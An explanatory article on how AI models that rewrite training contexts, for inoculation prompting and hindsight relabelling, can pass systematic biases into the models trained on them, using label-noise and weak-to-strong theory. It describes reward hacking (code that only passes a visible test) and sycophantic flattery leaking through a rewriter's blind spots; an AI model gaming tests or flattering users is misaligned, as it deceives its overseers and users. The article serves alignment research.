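# How Models That Rewrite Training Contexts Pass Their Biases into Aligned Models

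## What a context rewriter is and how it can go wrong

A context rewriter is an AI model that writes, edits or chooses training contexts for another model, called the trained model here. A training context is the text that the trained model is given in a training example, such as a system prompt, an instruction or an image caption, rather than the output it learns to produce. Developers use rewriters in alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as they intend, because the same output can teach a model different things in different contexts. A rewriter that describes examples badly can therefore change what the trained model learns, even if the outputs stay the same. If it makes the same mistake on thousands of examples, the trained model may develop a bias that the developers did not intend.

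The reason lies in how training works. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, given the text that comes before them. Fine-tuning, the stage in which developers adapt a general model with chosen examples, raises the probability of each example's answer given its context. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, write the quantity that training minimises as a sum, over all the examples, of

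−log p(y | s, x)

where s is the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation), x is the user's request and y is the answer. The vertical bar means "given". Change s or x and leave y alone, and training raises a different conditional probability. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes attaching labels about the evaluation to training data, describes the result as a different association between prompts and behaviours.

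### One answer through the pipeline

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on Python problems that each came with one visible test. One problem is to write a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number, and the test checks that the function returns 2 for the input 10. The answer in the training data always returns 2, so it passes the test but fails for inputs such as 15, where the correct result is 3. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets the score without doing the task.

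A model trained on that pair as it stands learns to answer a plain request for a function with code that only satisfies the visible test. Wichers and colleagues kept the answer but added an instruction before the problem, saying that the code should work only on the given test case and fail on every other input. In their notation, the pair (x, y) becomes (x′, y). The function that returns 2 now follows the prompt exactly. After training, they gave the model new problems without the added instruction. It wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than a model trained on the original prompts.

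This kind of instruction is called an inoculation prompt. It asks for an unwanted behaviour that is present in the training data, and developers remove the prompt when the model is deployed. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They add that it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

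Wichers and colleagues suggest that asking for a cheat during training makes cheating rarer afterwards because the prompt removes the pressure to learn it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before training the model gives the cheating function a probability of 0.01 under the plain prompt and 0.8 under the prompt that asks for a cheat. The loss −log p is then about 4.6 under the plain prompt and 0.2 under the other, so training has much less to change when the prompt asks for a cheat. This cannot fully explain the effect, because the inoculation prompts in the experiment described above worked even though none of them made the untrained model cheat, which Wichers and colleagues attribute to that model's poor grasp of instructions.

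The work described so far doesn't involve a rewriter. The researchers wrote the instruction by hand, and one sentence could fit a whole dataset of cheats. Real data is more mixed. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that inoculating only the examples with the unwanted behaviour, and keeping ordinary prompts on the rest, reduced leakage, which is the appearance of an unwanted behaviour under prompts that do not ask for it. But someone then has to sort the examples, and in their tests a cheat mislabelled as clean did far more damage than the reverse error.

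A context rewriter reads a request and an answer, classifies the answer as a cheat or not, and writes a new prompt to match. The developers train the model on the new prompt and the answer, then later run it under ordinary prompts. Both the classification and the wording can be wrong, and later steps won't catch the error unless the developers add a check. Wichers and colleagues list one limitation of inoculation as the need to know the unwanted behaviour in advance. When a rewriter does the job, it needs that knowledge instead, because it can't write a prompt that requests a behaviour it fails to detect.

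### Where developers use rewriters

Another use is hindsight relabelling, which replaces the original instruction of an attempt with one that describes what the attempt achieved. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did this with a script that chose the new instruction according to whether the model's answer was correct. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses a second model instead. In Ding's example, an agent (a model that works through a task in steps) searches seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit. The run fails its original task but is a complete and correct price comparison, so the rewriter leaves the run unchanged and writes a new request that the run fulfils. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot controller's own failures while the controller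 is still training.

Rewriters can also supply instructions for texts that never had any. For example, a model can take a recipe from the web and write a request that the recipe would answer well. Similarly, in recaptioning, a model writes new captions for training images, and an image generator then learns to produce each image from its new caption.

Some developers go further and rewrite the training documents themselves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama 3.1 8B to turn harmful web text into material that explains the harm. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

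That last case is output rewriting. During pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, a model learns to produce the documents it reads, including every phrase the rewriter chose. In context rewriting, the rewriter's words are only the context in which the model learns to produce something else. The rewriter's habits therefore affect the trained model's outputs less directly than in output rewriting, and a bias that passes through rewritten documents will not necessarily pass through rewritten prompts.

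Whether text is context or output depends on whether the training loss includes it. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes inoculation runs that computed the loss on all tokens (words or pieces of words), including those of the system prompt and the user's message. A model trained this way learns to produce the inoculation prompt as well as the answer. OpenAI's fine-tuning service computes the loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the prompt serves only as context. Computing the loss on all tokens made inoculation suppress accompanying traits more strongly. Similarly, the same rewritten caption is context for an image generator but output for a model that learns to describe images.

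Much of the evidence on rewriters' mistakes is indirect. Inoculation experiments mostly use a few hand-written prompts rather than a rewriter. Studies of machine paraphrase tend to measure the paraphrase without training a second model on it. Relabelling studies do train models on machine-written instructions, but they mainly measure task success, and a model can score better while also learning a bias. Any conclusions about alignment training are therefore inferences from these related cases.

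### Four kinds of mistake

The simplest mistake is omission. The rewriter fails to detect that the function that always returns 2 is a cheat, so it leaves the prompt unchanged and the pair goes into training without inoculation.

Invention is the reverse error, in which the new context describes something that is not in the output. Suppose the training data also contained an honest answer, such as a function that correctly finds the smallest prime divisor of any number. If a rewriter put the cheating instruction in front of that answer, the trained model would learn to respond to a request for broken code with working code. In hindsight relabelling, a rewriter might turn the supplier search into a request for the cheapest firm with overnight delivery, although the agent never looked at delivery times. Ding guards against this with an earlier step that lists what the run achieved and a rule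 that the run's observations must support every factual claim in the new request.

A rewriter can also mention the right thing but misstate it, which is distortion. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that offers chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. A small language model, asked to paraphrase the sentence, dropped the hedge and attributed the enlargement to the disease. In a training context, a rewriter could similarly turn a note that an answer "may" contain an error into a note that it does. Much smaller differences can also matter. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, an inoculation prompt lost much of its effect when the instruction was to "respond", instead of "behave", as if the user's solution were correct.

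A rewriter can also have a habitual style that pushes all its rewrites the same way, even if no single rewrite is wrong. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared students' own revisions of 86 essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, with revisions by three commercial models. They placed each draft on a numerical map of meaning. The students' changes were small and scattered, while the models' changes were larger and mostly went in one direction, whichever model did the editing. The shift in meaning persisted even when the models were told to correct only grammar. One of these grammar edits also reversed a student's claim, changing a remark that the perks did not outweigh the cons into one that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A rewriter may pass on more than wording, since experiments on subliminal learning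 suggest that a trait can travel from one model to another through text that never mentions it.

### Random and systematic error

How much these mistakes matter depends on their pattern. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item, from systematic error, which departs from the truth consistently and predictably. A rewriter's random errors are unrelated to the content of the example, while its systematic errors recur on examples of a certain kind. A systematic error of omission is a blind spot. For example, a rewriter might recognise code that returns a fixed answer but miss every case of code that alters the test file.

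In the certainty study by Belem and colleagues, five language models changed the expressed certainty in 37.5 to 64 per cent of the scientific findings they paraphrased. Across the rewriting tasks, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One Claude model raised the certainty of 20 per cent of medical sentences after one paraphrase and of 40 per cent after five. A language model scored the certainty, and its scores tracked the average human judgement better than a typical individual annotator's did. But the human annotators agreed only weakly with each other (about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so the direction of the shift is more reliable than its exact size.

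Average accuracy doesn't show this difference, because it counts all mistakes equally, wherever they occur. In an invented set of 1,000 coding answers, 200 contain code that returns a fixed answer, 50 alter the test file, and 750 are honest. Two rewriters each overlook 50 cheats and make no other mistake.

| | Misses at random | Has a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers described correctly | 160 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
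| Altered test files described correctly | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Honest answers described correctly | 750 of 750 | 750 of 750 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |

With the first rewriter, the trained model sees most examples of each cheat under a prompt that asks for it. With the second, it sees every example of an altered test file under an ordinary prompt, as though altering the file were the normal way to answer. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because the second rewriter would miss the altered test files in the new examples too.

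*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes the same point with a simulation from the social sciences, where researchers use labels to estimate how a treatment relates to an outcome. One simulated annotator flipped 15 per cent of labels at random and was 85.0 per cent accurate. Another was 93.8 per cent accurate but missed 30 per cent of positive cases in the untreated group and only 3 per cent in the treated group. A third was 93.6 per cent accurate but missed more positive cases in the treated group. Highly accurate labels still produced substantial bias in the estimate, and annotators with nearly the same accuracy produced very different biases. Training a language model differs from estimating a treatment effect, but in both cases average accuracy can hide errors concentrated in one group.

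Checking a sample by hand may also turn up too few mistakes to show whether they have anything in common. Ding cut the share of invalid new requests from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent by requiring a second, independently trained model to approve each one. The lower figure comes from human annotators, who found only about four invalid requests among 137 accepted ones from web tasks. Ding acknowledges that leftover bias in the judging models may still affect rare types of task.

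## Theory: what a model learns when its training contexts are described wrongly

The simplest rewriter to analyse reads only the prompt and never the response. Write c for the accurate context, c′ for the context that the rewriter puts in its place, and y for the response. Training lowers the average of −log p(y | c′), and that average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A model that fits the data perfectly therefore learns

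p(y | c′) = Σ p(c | c′) p(y | c)

The sum runs over every accurate context c that the rewriter turned into c′, and p(c | c′) is the fraction of examples with context c′ whose accurate context was c. The formula assumes that the rewriter has not read the response y. In that case, c′ gives no information about y beyond what c already gives, so p(y | c) can replace p(y | c, c′).

A rewriter that drops instructions about length would turn requests to explain photosynthesis in one sentence and in one page into the same prompt, "Explain photosynthesis". If two thirds of the original requests asked for a sentence, the trained model answers with a sentence two thirds of the time and with a page otherwise, rather than always writing a paragraph. The model still gives both kinds of answer and loses only the information about when users want each one.

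This result predates language-model rewriters. Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels*, pointed out that an image generator trained on randomly corrupted labels learns the corrupted relation between label and image, and so produces images of classes other than the one requested. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DELTA*, derived a similar mixture for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Their proof also assumes that the faulty label depends only on the image's true label.

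In principle, developers could undo some of this mixing. Thekumparampil and colleagues use a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true label becomes each observed one. Suppose there are two labels and the rewriter swaps them with probability δ. By their bound, the generator's distance from the truth is at most 1/(1 − 2δ) times the distance measured on the corrupted labels. That factor is 1.25 when δ is 0.1 and 5 when δ is 0.4. At 0.5 the bound breaks down, because the observed label gives no information about the true one. Similarly, if a rewriter merges two contexts completely, no later calculation can recover the clean behaviour, because many different clean behaviours would produce exactly the same training data.

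Rewriting contexts also leaves the responses unedited, so the overall frequency of each response stays the same. A model's outputs can therefore look normal in aggregate even when they don't match their prompts. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) describes this pattern in a diffusion model trained on corrupted class labels, which kept its image quality but stopped following the labels. Wu, Cui and colleagues found that quality fell as well, so wrong contexts may also make the outputs themselves worse.

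### When the rewriter reads the response

A rewriter that writes inoculation prompts does read the response. Take 1,000 responses, of which 300 show an unwanted trait such as flattery. When the rewriter detects flattery, it flags the example by adding a request for flattery to the prompt. It detects 90 per cent of the flattering responses (its sensitivity, s) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones (its false-alarm rate, f). So 30 flattering responses keep their ordinary prompts, along with 665 clean ones. A model that fits this data perfectly flatters in 30 out of 695 cases under an ordinary prompt, or 4.3 per cent. With q for the trait's share of all responses, the general formula is

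q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

Without the rewriter the figure would be 30 per cent, so even this imperfect one helps a great deal. Nearly all the remaining flattery comes from the misses. Removing them would lower the figure from 4.3 per cent to zero, while removing the false alarms would lower it only to 4.1. This fits the finding by Dymkiewicz and colleagues that leakage rose at every rate of misses they tested.

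The same 30 misses could instead all fall in medical questions, a topic that makes up 10 per cent of the data. Flattery is as common there as elsewhere, so the topic has 30 flattering responses. The rewriter misses all of them and catches all 270 in the other topics. The table shows what share of the examples that keep an ordinary prompt are flattering. The counts are averages, so some are fractions.

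| | Misses spread evenly | All misses in medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | 30 of 695 (4.3%) | 30 of 695 (4.3%) |
| Medical questions | 3 of 69.5 (4.3%) | 30 of 96.5 (31%) |
| Other topics | 27 of 625.5 (4.3%) | 0 of 598.5 (0%) |

On medical questions, the trained model flatters slightly more often than it would without a rewriter, because the rewriter's misses leave all the flattery in place and its false alarms remove a few clean examples.

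The overall rate of flattery now depends on what users ask. If half of them ask medical questions, the model trained with evenly spread misses still flatters 4.3 per cent of the time, while the model trained with misses concentrated in medical answers flatters about 16 per cent of the time. Checking the trained model with the rewriter wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the rewriter cannot detect flattery in medical answers.

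Errors can also depend on the form the trait takes. Suppose the rewriter catches all 270 blatant cases of flattery and misses 30 subtle ones, spread across every topic. All the flattery that the model learns under ordinary prompts is then subtle. The mixture formula would predict that the leftover 4.3 per cent resembles flattery in general, because it assumes the rewriter is equally likely to miss every flattering response. The prediction is wrong here because c′ carries information about y that c doesn't.

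### What the example assumes

These figures hold only if the model fits the data perfectly, the data has enough examples in each topic, and the model's habits from before fine-tuning have no effect. The model must also be able to tell from the request that a question is medical. Users' prompts must resemble the ordinary prompts in training, and the false-alarm rate must be the same everywhere.

The assumption about topics matters most. A model that took no account of topic would flatter 4.3 per cent of the time everywhere, even though the rewriter's mistakes were all in one topic. Real models probably take partial account of topic. If the model's rate in each topic were halfway between that topic's own figure and the overall figure, it would flatter in about 18 per cent of medical answers and 2 per cent of others. Generalising across topics in this way does not reduce the total amount of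 flattery, but people with medical questions get less of it and everyone else gets slightly more.

The total falls only if the model fits the data less closely than it could. For example, it might learn from the other 90 per cent of the data that flattery appears only on request, and apply that rule to medical questions despite the examples that contradict it. The theory of weak supervision, discussed below, bears on how likely this is.

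### Label noise and measurement error

Research on label noise distinguishes mistakes by what they depend on. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) sets out three types:

- Uniform (or symmetric) noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Class-dependent noise has different error rates for different true labels, but treats all examples of one class alike.
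- Example-dependent noise (usually "instance-dependent" in the literature) has error rates that also vary with the content of the example.

The evenly spread misses are class-dependent noise, because the rewriter is wrong about 10 per cent of flattering responses and 5 per cent of clean ones. The medical blind spot is example-dependent noise.

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives a condition that shows why the blind spot is worse. When noise depends on the example, its method requires the miss rate and the false-alarm rate to add up to less than 1 at every input. If the sum is exactly 1, the noisy label carries no information about the true one, and if it is above 1, the noisy label is evidence for the opposite label. Averaged over all topics, the rewriter easily meets the condition, at 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. On medical questions the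 sum is 1 + 0.05 = 1.05, so the rewriter's flag is slightly misleading there.

Most of this research concerns wrong labels on what a model learns to predict. A rewriter's mistakes are in the context, so they are closer to what statisticians call measurement error in an explanatory variable. Random error of this kind usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. Without errors, the trained model would flatter whenever asked and never otherwise. With the evenly spread errors, it flatters in 89 per cent of cases when asked (270 of 305) and in 4.3 per cent otherwise, so the prompt has less effect on the behaviour.

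Systematic error doesn't always do harm. In a simulation in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, the true slope between two variables was 0.50. The estimate was 0.49 both with no error and with systematic error in the predictor, while random error reduced it. An error that shifts every measurement equally shifts the fitted line but doesn't change its slope. By analogy, a rewriter that makes every prompt a little more formal may do little damage, because the prompts still differ in the ways that matter.

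Errors are damaging when they correlate with the outcome. Statisticians call an error in an explanatory variable differential if it still depends on the outcome after controlling for the variable's true value and the other variables. In recall bias, the standard medical example, people who have fallen ill may remember past exposures differently from people who haven't. A rewriter that reads the response can easily make differential errors, because the response is the outcome the trained model learns to predict.

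TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, give a real case with the same structure. They applied Perspective, a classifier of toxic language, to 448,000 comments on news sites. It was 92 per cent accurate against human annotations, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity, though the correlation was only 0.12. They then used likes and toxicity to predict whether a comment disclosed an identity. With Perspective's labels in place of the human ones, the regression estimated the direct link between likes and disclosure so poorly that a researcher might have rejected that link. Perspective's input was the comment itself, which contained the disclosure that the regression was trying to predict.

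TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that systematic errors can bias a result in any direction, and that even random errors can exaggerate an effect in models with several variables. A language model's context contains many features, so we can't assume that random error will only weaken a relationship.

### Why more data does not help

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, write down the bias that machine-made labels introduce into an estimate. For a label that is either 0 or 1, it is the average over the whole population of

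(machine label − true label) × (ψ₁ − ψ₀)

where ψ₁ and ψ₀ are the contributions that an example makes to the estimating equation when its label is 1 and when it is 0. Correctly labelled examples add nothing. The number of examples doesn't appear anywhere.

The formula covers most maximum-likelihood estimates, which include those found by minimising −log p. In fine-tuning, the counterpart of ψ is the gradient, the direction in which an example pushes the model's parameters. A wrong context replaces the correct push with a different one. If the mistakes all fall on flattering medical answers, the wrong pushes point in much the same direction, and doubling the dataset doubles them along with the correct ones. This is only an analogy, since a language model has billions of parameters and no unique best setting of them.

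In the flattery example, chance alone would move the 31 per cent in medical questions by about 5 percentage points either way (one standard error) with 1,000 examples, and by about 0.15 points with a million. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its bias. The same is true of the 4.3 per cent from evenly spread misses, because random errors in a context also cause bias. That bias is small everywhere, while a blind spot concentrates it.

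Errors that cancel on average can still distort comparisons between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a language model that scores one group of people δ/2 too high and an equally large group δ/2 too low. The average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ. These errors are in the outcome rather than the context, but a rewriter that exaggerates a trait in one topic and understates it in another would create a similar false contrast between the topics.

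### When the trained model can correct its rewriter

Models are sometimes more accurate than the labels they learn from, although everything so far assumes that the trained model reproduces whatever is in the data. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model (the student) learns from a weaker one (the teacher) and ends up more accurate than it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the 2023 experiment that made the idea well known, in which a GPT-4-level model, trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

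In that research the teacher supplies answers, while a rewriter supplies contexts. But when a rewriter misses a flattering response, the training data pairs that response with an ordinary prompt, and for that prompt it has the same effect as a wrong answer from a weak teacher.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give conditions under which a student corrects such mistakes. A teacher model that always gives the same answer to the same input mislabels some inputs every time, so they reject the usual assumption that label errors are random. Whether the student corrects these errors depends on whether it can learn the wrong labels without doing worse on other inputs.

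Their argument relies on neighbours, which are inputs that resemble each other, such as paraphrases of one review. Within each true class, let α be the share of examples that the teacher labels wrongly. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The teacher is right more often than not, so α is below one half.
- Correctly and wrongly labelled examples are close neighbours. If the student gets a large enough share of the correctly labelled examples right, the neighbours of those examples must make up at least k times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. Lang and colleagues call this expansion.
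- The student is robust, meaning that it gives most inputs the same label as their neighbours.
- The student fits the teacher's labels reasonably well.

The student's true error is then at most

(its disagreement with the teacher) + α(1 − 1.5k) + (a penalty for inputs where it isn't robust)

If the penalty is negligible, the student is guaranteed to beat the teacher when its disagreement with the teacher is below 1.5kα. A large k means that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours. A robust student can't copy the wrong labels without also getting those neighbours wrong, so fitting the more numerous correct labels leads it to correct the wrong ones.

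Lang and colleagues tried this on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model's representation of the text.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error (α) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
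| Measured expansion (k) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with teacher | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Threshold for correction (1.5kα) | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Student's true error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The student's figures are the worst of five training runs. The student corrected more than half of the teacher's errors on negative reviews and none on positive ones, as the thresholds predict. Whether a student corrects errors also depends on its design. Lang and colleagues note that a classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the teacher exactly, errors included.

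This suggests that a rewriter's misses are easier to correct when they are scattered, because each flattering answer left in the data is surrounded by clean answers to similar requests. Misses concentrated in a recognisable topic, such as medicine, are harder to correct, because the model can learn to flatter there without affecting its answers elsewhere. Even scattered misses may persist, because the theory doesn't apply completely to language models. Its classifiers give one label per input, so a minority of wrong labels doesn't change the output. A language model learns proportions and usually samples from them, so if 31 per cent of the training answers are flattering, 31 per cent of the model's answers can be too.

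*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sharpens the contrast between noise and blind spots. It analyses a teacher and student that both predict a number from a weighted sum of features. If the teacher lacks an important feature that the student can represent, the student does worse learning from the teacher's labels than from true labels, even with infinite data. With suitably scaled features, the extra error is half the square of the missing weight, so a missing weight of 0.4 adds 0.08. The paper also proves that a student can beat its teacher by filtering out the noise left over from the teacher's training, but the proof assumes that the teacher has no blind spots.

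*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that in one kind of simple network, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, a very large gain when the teacher is already good. With other learning targets or stopping times, the gain is smaller or disappears. Many theories of weak-to-strong generalization also assume the student has some advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely it fits, or an early end to training. Developers control when training stops, and stopping early conflicts with the perfect fitting assumed in the flattery example.

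*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives the most hopeful result for blind spots. In one of its models, the student learns the easy features of a task from the teacher and uses its own broader pretraining for hard features that the teacher can't capture. The student in Wu, Zhang and colleagues' analysis starts from zero, so it has no such knowledge. A large language model does, and it may have learned in pretraining that an honest medical answer doesn't flatter. But fine-tuning on thousands of flattering medical answers would work against that knowledge, and neither analysis shows which would have the larger effect.

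*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) comes closest to the case of one neglected topic. It studies a teacher whose errors depend on a minority group, such as cows photographed in a desert when most cows in the data stand in pastures. With enough teacher-labelled examples, the student always improves on the teacher if the minority has the same share in both models' training data. If the shares differ, the student can fail to improve on the teacher however many examples it gets. In the paper's example of this failure, the minority makes up 40 per cent of the teacher's data and 10 per cent of the student's, and the two groups look very different.

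Experiments on four image datasets agreed with the theory. Surprisingly, when the teacher had learned from skewed data, giving the student more balanced data reduced the student's advantage over the teacher. This suggests a risk for developers who build a rewriter on one mix of topics and then use it on another. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the student again on the examples where it was most confident, which raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Their theory assumes that both models can fully represent the task, so it doesn't cover a rewriter that can't detect a trait at all.

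Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that developers can't always tell in advance from unlabelled data whether a model will correct its rewriter's errors. In the paper's main case, the student (here, the trained model) fully inherits any error of its teacher (the rewriter) that it can represent and filters out the rest, so a more capable student can inherit more of the teacher's mistakes.

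They illustrate the problem with three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The teacher's answer is 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. If the correct answer is ½u + v, the teacher's average squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so training increased the error. If the correct answer is −½u − v, the teacher's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so training reduced it. The inputs, the teacher's answers and the trained student are the same in both cases.

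A set of examples with correct labels can distinguish the two cases. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how much the other evidence leaves undetermined, not on the size of the student's representation, so it can be modest even for a large model. Their proofs cover students that learn linearly, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. For a rewriter, the equivalent would be a sample of responses that people have checked for the trait, with enough from each topic to reveal a blind spot.

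## Theory and measurement: why several rewriters can share one mistake

Checking responses by hand is slow, so developers may prefer to run several rewriters on the same examples and trust the descriptions they agree on. When the rewriters fail on different examples, one may catch a cheat that another misses. But this method works badly if the rewriters have correlated errors, meaning that two of them make mistakes together more often than their separate error rates would predict.

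The theory of such combinations comes from weak supervision, which trains models on labels inferred from several imperfect sources instead of labels people have checked. Each source, called a labeler, can be a person, a rule or a model. Before writing the new prompt, a rewriter acts as a labeler when it decides whether an answer contains a cheat or flattery.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

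Observers who compile a medical record can misreport a patient's response. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the true response. The usual form of their model assumes that the observers err independently once the truth is fixed. The probability of seeing a particular set of labels is then

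Σ P(y) × P(label₁ | y) × P(label₂ | y) × …

where the sum runs over the possible true answers y. The EM algorithm fits this model by alternating between two steps. It starts from a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority vote, and calculates each observer's error rates as if the guess were correct. Then it uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each possible answer is, with more weight on the observers who seem more accurate. The two steps repeat until the numbers settle.

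*Data Programming* (2016) applied this idea to machine learning. Users write labelling functions, small programs that each label part of the data and may contradict one another. A function for finding married couples might label two names as a couple whenever the word "married" stands between them, and so mislabel a sentence about a postponed wedding. A statistical model estimates how accurate each function is and combines their outputs into probable labels. The developers then train the final model on these labels. Ratner, Bach and colleagues built the first complete system of this kind, *Snorkel* (2017). Models trained with it performed, on average, within 3.6 per cent of models trained on large hand-labelled datasets.

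With three labelers and two possible labels, no repeated guessing is necessary. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, solve the problem directly. Code both the labels and the truth as +1 or −1, and let aᵢ be the average of labelᵢ × truth. A labeler that is right with probability p has a = 2p − 1, so a is 1 for a perfect labeler and 0 for a coin flip. Let E₁₂ be the average of label₁ × label₂, which anyone can calculate without knowing the truth. Since truth × truth is always 1,

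E₁₂ = E[(label₁ × truth) × (label₂ × truth)] = a₁a₂

The last step holds only if the labelers are right or wrong independently of each other. Three labelers give three such equations, and solving them yields

a₁ = √(E₁₂E₁₃ / E₂₃)

Two labelers give one equation with two unknowns. Even with three, the square root does not determine the sign, because three labelers that are always wrong agree as often as three that are always right. Fu and colleagues choose the sign by assuming the labels are better than random on average. The formula also requires each labeler to be equally accurate on both kinds of example. The Dawid-Skene method does not require this, because it estimates a separate error rate for each true answer.

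Suppose three labelers are each right 80 per cent of the time, so each has a = 0.6. If their errors are independent, every pair has an average product of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the formula correctly returns 0.6. A majority vote is wrong when at least two labelers are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

If the second labeler copies the first, the two always agree, so E₁₂ is 1, while E₁₃ and E₂₃ are still 0.36. For each of these two labelers, the formula gives √(1 × 0.36 / 0.36) = 1, or perfect accuracy. For the independent labeler, it gives √(0.36 × 0.36 / 1) = 0.36, or an accuracy of 68 per cent. The first two labelers always form the majority, so the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, as often as any one labeler alone. The middle column below shows what happens if the second labeler copies the first on a random half of the examples.

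| | Independent errors | Second copies first half the time | Second always copies first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote wrong | 10.4% | 15.2% | 20% |
| Estimated accuracy of first and second | 80% | 91% | 100% |
| Estimated accuracy of third | 80% | 72% | 68% |
| True accuracy of each | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Weighting the votes by estimated accuracy doesn't help, because the only labeler with independent information gets the least weight.

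Real models can produce the same failure. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the models' majority vote matched the human majority 72.0 per cent of the time, and the Dawid-Skene method did so 70.7 per cent of the time. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, combined the judgements of 11 to 20 small language models on six classification and preference datasets. The Dawid-Skene method beat majority voting on three datasets and lost on three, including one where its accuracy was 55 per cent against 70 per cent for majority voting.

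### A mistake that every rewriter makes

Agreement between labelers doesn't reveal errors they all make. Suppose three rewriters each label 1,000 answers as flattering or clean. On 970 of them, each rewriter is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The other 30 are about medicine, and all three rewriters label every one as clean.

Each rewriter's accuracy is about 95 per cent if those 30 answers really are clean, and about 92 per cent if they are flattering. The labels are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the labels must give the same estimate. The three-labeler formula gives 95 per cent, and adding a fourth rewriter that makes the same mistake wouldn't change that.

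Now suppose that the 30 answers are flattering and the third rewriter detects them all. The formula gives an accuracy of 95 per cent for the two rewriters with the blind spot and 92 per cent for the one without it. The true figures are the other way round. The formula treats disagreement with the majority as evidence of error, but the majority is wrong on these 30 answers. The assumption that labels are better than random holds across the whole dataset but fails inside the blind spot.

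Disagreement is still useful if people look at the examples behind it. In the second case, they would notice that one rewriter consistently differs from the others on the 30 medical answers, while in the first case nothing would draw attention to those answers.

### Finding out which labelers depend on each other

Weak-supervision researchers have long known that labelers are rarely independent, and several methods try to find the links between them without true labels. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that predicts each labeler's output from all the others' outputs, averaging over the unknown truth. A penalty shrinks weak links to zero, and the method keeps the rest. If labelers are linked only in pairs, the number of unlabelled examples needed grows roughly as n log n for n labelers, although the number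 of possible pairs grows as n². On real tasks such as extracting facts from medical abstracts, the method raised F1, a score that combines missed and false detections, by an average of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

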